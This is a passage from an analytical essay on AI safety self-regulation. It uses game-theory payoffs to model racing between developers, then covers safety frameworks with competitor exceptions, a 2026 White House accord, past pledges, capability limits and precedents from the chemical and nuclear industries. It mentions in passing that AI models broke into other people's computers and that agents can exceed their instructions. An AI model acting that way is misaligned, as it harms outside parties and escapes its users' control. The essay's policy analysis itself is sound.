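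Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed something more predictable than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". OpenAI has said it expects to have to pause again. It could make the next pause depend less on a scandal by publishing which test results or security failures would stop a training run, and who would have to agree before the run restarted.

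## Competition between companies and joint commitments

A company that announces in advance what would make it pause also shows its rivals when they could overtake it. Even a company with good habits, a strong safety chief and a board that listens has to consider this, because it loses more from a delay when competitors keep going.

### Why speed pays whatever the rival does

In this example, two AI developers each decide whether to test their next model carefully or launch it fast. The profit figures below are invented, with the first company's given first.

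| | Second company is careful | Second company is fast |
|---|---|---|
| First company is careful | 8 and 8 | 3 and 10 |
| First company is fast | 10 and 3 | 5 and 5 |

If the second company is careful, the first earns 10 by going fast and 8 by taking care. If the second goes fast, the first earns 5 by doing the same and 3 by taking care. Going fast earns 2 more either way. The second company faces the same choice, so both go fast and earn 5, although each would have earned 8 if both had taken care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out harm to outsiders, so the result may be much worse than it looks.

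A sound safety culture can lead managers to accept a payoff of 3 when they could have had 5, but probably not for many launches in a row. Managers may also conclude that the world is safer if a careful company stays in front, and that their own company must therefore keep up with its competitors. They may be right, but managers at every company can believe that theirs is the careful one.

Now suppose that a company that goes fast suffers a loss of 3 itself. It then earns 7 against a careful rival and 2 against a fast one, compared with 8 and 3 for a careful company. Any loss above 2 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does.

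In practice the cost usually depends on chance. If a fast launch gains the company 2 but has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a slower launch is more profitable only if the company expects to lose more than 40 in a disaster, because 5 per cent of 40 is 2. But the company may never have to pay that much. If the disaster costs outsiders 100 but the company goes bankrupt after paying 30, its expected cost is only 1.5 and the fast launch is still more profitable.

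The companies could also keep each other careful without an outside penalty, because they compete again with every new model. Suppose each promises to be careful for as long as the other is. A company that breaks the promise earns 2 more in that round, then 5 instead of 8 in every later round. It does better by keeping the promise if it values each round at 40 per cent or more of the one before. But this only works if each company can quickly see what the other has done and neither believes that one victory will settle the race. AI developers train their models in secret, and some people in the industry think the first company to automate AI research could gain a permanent lead.

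The example may exaggerate how much a company loses by being careful. Anthropic got the highest score in Stelling and colleagues' study of safety frameworks and was growing faster than OpenAI in 2026, so a company can be somewhat more careful than a rival without ruining its business.

### What could make speed expensive

Liability is the most direct source of a private cost, because courts make the company that did the harm pay for it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI broke a Californian law on computer access and argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But legal uncertainty weakens the incentive, because a company that cannot tell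 which laws apply to its models may discount the risk or hope to escape liability.

An insurer can turn a rare future loss into a yearly premium, and can charge careful companies less if it can identify them. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from some business policies. Under these exclusions, companies bear more of the loss themselves but get no discount for taking care.

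Business customers can refuse to buy agents that exceed their instructions and demand audits in their contracts. Threats from such customers helped push Microsoft to act in 2002. But customers mostly protect themselves, and have little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to harm strangers. Recruitment may matter more in AI than in most industries because a few employees are very hard to replace, but the shares those employees own also give them a reason to want speed.

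The threat of reputational damage is a weaker incentive for safety than it seems, because the public often blames the whole industry for one company's accident. If an accident does 3 units of damage to public trust and two companies share it equally, the company that caused it bears only 1.5 units.

Investors can push companies toward safety or away from it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Sam Altman put off OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". The delay might make restraint easier, because listed companies face pressure over their results every quarter. It probably didn't cost OpenAI much, since the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Those investors also want growth.

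### Safety frameworks with an exit

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' dangerous abilities advanced faster than its safeguards. It added in a later version that it might lower its own requirements if a rival crossed a danger threshold without comparable protections, and that it would then press the US government to regulate.

The February 2026 revision went much further. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still intends to delay a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Its stated reason was that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral promises made little sense if competitors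 were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security without government help. It promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

Anthropic had promised to take care even against a fast rival, which in the example means accepting 3 when it could have had 5. It withdrew that promise and kept a narrower one for times when it is ahead. When several developers keep overtaking one another, none may ever have a significant lead, so the narrower promise might rarely apply.

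Chris Painter of METR, who read a draft, welcomed the emphasis on openness but told Time he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger can rise gradually without setting off an alarm because there are no fixed thresholds. Defenders can fairly reply that Anthropic still paused its riskier training six months later. But its models had just broken into other people's computers, so this was an easy case for pausing.

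OpenAI added its own exception to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If OpenAI can confirm that a rival has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its requirements. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly. It also promised to "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

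OpenAI reasoned that once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere, strict safeguards on its own model protect fewer people. This argument is strongest when the rival's model is free to download. Critics thought the clause could allow a race to the bottom. It would stop OpenAI from becoming the least safe company, but it ties OpenAI's standard to that of the least safe rival. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 80, OpenAI could drop to 81 and still be more protective, while letting through 19 requests instead of one. The condition about overall risk should rule out a change that large, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met. It has not publicly announced using the clause.

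Google DeepMind similarly wrote in its 2025 framework that it might adopt the measures only if other developers did too. These reservations are more honest than an unconditional promise that a company would drop under pressure. They also show that three of the leading developers do not expect to keep their standards if competitors don't, which makes agreements between companies much more important.

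### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. The signatories were Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments:

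1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

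This is close to the three lines model that banks use, with a board committee on top. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that a law might eventually make sense.

Mark Zuckerberg wrote the first draft of the accord. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), the idea came from a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for the Chinese president. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to the text, but their companies did not sign. Apple did not sign either. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon leaves two of the largest cloud providers outside the agreement, but it does not show that they reject the measures, since both already publish safety frameworks.

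The accord had no deadlines at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force in early December. By 31 December 2026 each company is due to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and no commitment on whether they will publish anything.

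Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. Semafor called the accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and Trump called it "morally binding". The government applied some pressure when the task force began work in October, telling companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). But Trump opposes new federal legislation on AI safety, so the companies have little reason to think a broken promise would lead to a law while he is president.

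The accord calls for the biggest changes at the companies that have done the least on safety. OpenAI already has a board safety committee, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have outside evaluators. At xAI, where the safety team has reportedly been tiny, a working internal team would be a substantial change. It could also help the other companies by narrowing the advantage xAI gets from spending less on safety. Meta's board committee will consist of directors whom Zuckerberg has the votes to remove.

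None of the four commitments requires a company to delay or cancel a model, so a company could meet every deadline and launch what it would have launched anyway. The accord may still make rushing a launch slightly more expensive for the company, because an auditor's warning that managers ignored would be useful evidence in a lawsuit.

### How companies kept earlier pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House. Among other things, the companies said they would test models before release, let outside experts try to break them, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nine more companies, including Apple, joined later.

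In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that made those commitments on what they had publicly disclosed by 2025. The average score was just over half, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so some of those 11 may protect their weights well. Outsiders cannot tell which ones do, and that limits how much a promise to protect them can reassure a rival.

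In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The twelve included Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but not IBM or Inflection AI, two other American signatories. xAI published only a draft by the deadline and took about six months to finish it.

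The frameworks were often weaker than the pledge. Amazon and xAI included conditions for halting a release but none for halting development, and the Canadian developer Cohere included neither. xAI's framework set out thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

| Pledge | Signatories | Deadline | Promise to hold back a model | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 7, later 16 | None | No | Average score just over half |
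| Seoul, 2024 | 16, later 20 | February 2025 | Yes, above thresholds each company sets | 12 frameworks by December 2025 |
| White House accord, 2026 | 6 | December 2026 and January 2027 | No | Too early to judge |

Companies have been fairly good at keeping promises that anyone can quickly check, such as publishing a document, and less good at keeping promises that would limit what they do. Most of the accord's deadlines are for promises of the first kind. The companies will probably hire their auditors roughly on time, but that will be very weak evidence of how they would respond to a bad audit.

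### A standards body without a regulator

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more permanent arrangement, an American body that would test frontier models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokers and is funded by them. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing such a body by mid-September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch one by early 2027, without government oversight.

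An AI standards body without government oversight would lack much of what makes FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, effective. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA itself. If an AI standards body cannot stop a company from selling its models, developers can leave after failing a test, or never join if they expect to fail.

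A voluntary body would still be useful if it produced a common test. In the repeated version of the two-company example, each company has to know whether the other is being careful, and at present they cannot reliably compare their results. Large customers and insurers could also require a pass, which would put some pressure on companies to meet the standard.

Elon Musk suggested in September that American and Chinese developers should test each other's models before release. Rivals would look harder for flaws than an auditor who hopes to be rehired. But they would also have reason to learn what they could about the model and to exaggerate its flaws, so someone neutral would have to check their reports.

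### Agreed limits on capability

The most ambitious proposal would limit how capable models may become. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested using perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and if that probability rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Lower perplexity after the first stage of training generally means a more capable model.

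Each company would commit not to go below a certain level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. It would then move to the next level, which would have a new safety requirement. This resembles a safety framework, except that every company would use the same measure.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they reasoned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was far beyond their understanding. They also wrote that they would rather never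 build superintelligence than surrender that control. Their post fits OpenAI's position in the two-company example, since a company loses much less by accepting a limit if its rivals accept it too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the post as an appeal for AI labs to agree, not as a limit that OpenAI has already imposed on itself.

Four days later, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures, of a kind that companies rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. But he thought perplexity had serious drawbacks as a limit. It covers only the first stage of training and misses much of what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to hack a network.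 Companies could easily game the limit. They would also have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which it would not restrict. This is the same multitask problem that arises with executive pay.

Another approach would restrict the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition that companies couldn't avoid by renaming their projects. Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would be simple and hard to evade, but it would also restrict safety research. They prefer to exempt some safety and product work, and to count doubtful cases as capability work. Companies would use their lawyers mainly to argue for exemptions, since much research makes models both safer and more useful.

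Any limit also requires companies to reveal enough for others to check that they are keeping to it. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how it divides up its computing power. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it expects these figures to change if developers coordinate on slowing down, which implies that it would behave differently if its rivals did. Competition also hinders checking. For example, Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers.

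American antitrust law could be another obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back products may be restricting competition illegally. Pachocki's version might reduce that risk, since each company would adopt the limits on its own. A government could remove most of the legal doubt by approving a narrow safety agreement.

### What self-regulation achieved in chemicals and nuclear power

The main argument for self-regulation is that companies understand their models better than legislators do and can change a standard within weeks. Johnson said that technological change had made the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete, which illustrates how hard it is to write detailed law for this technology. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step"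 but accepts that it leaves questions open.

Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the harm, because developers make unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on other people. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology takes a more moderate view in Rubio-Licht's report. She thinks outside testing is essential but cannot change what companies do without measurement standards, clearly assigned responsibility and a duty to fix what the testers find.

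American chemical manufacturers set up a self-regulation program called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members of the main trade association had to adopt its codes on pollution, accidents and other hazards, but for years the program had no outside checks and no real penalties for companies that ignored the codes.

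In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found no evidence that members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme cut pollution faster than other chemical companies, and some evidence that they cut it more slowly. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Membership may have reassured regulators and neighbours enough to reduce the pressure on the worst plants.

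The same two economists found that Responsible Care reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. Different incentives plausibly explain the contrast. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on people outside it. If this explanation is right, the White House accord should work best against failures that hurt AI companies themselves, such as the theft of their models, and worst against harm to other people.

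The most encouraging precedent is in nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspectors, many of them on loan from other plants, visit each plant roughly every two years and grade it. INPO shows chief executives one another's grades in private, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. Unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical American reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to around zero two decades later. This decline was not all due to INPO, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules over the same period and operators gained experience.

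INPO had advantages that AI companies lack. Most of its members were local monopolies, so a utility that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to a rival. Members also believed that another serious accident anywhere could close the whole industry. INPO also had the backing of a regulator that could shut plants down. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then pressed the owner's board much harder, and the company's top executives left.

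Like the nuclear utilities, AI companies fear that one disaster could bring a crackdown on all of them. But they compete far more fiercely, and no American regulator can close an AI laboratory the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. The chemical and nuclear evidence therefore supports Pascal's main point that voluntary standards need a real penalty behind them. It does not show that government has to write the standards, since the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) wrote its own and often required more than the law did.

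Companies that already take safety precautions have a commercial reason to support a law requiring them, since it would also bind less careful rivals. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require leading developers to admit embedded evaluators. OpenAI had begun to arrange for such evaluators anyway, so the bill would require relatively little change from it.

The companies could also create a penalty themselves. In the two-company example, each could deposit 3 with a neutral third party and lose it if an auditor found that it had skipped the agreed tests. That would be enough if the auditor caught every breach, but if the auditor caught only half, the deposit would have to be more than 4.
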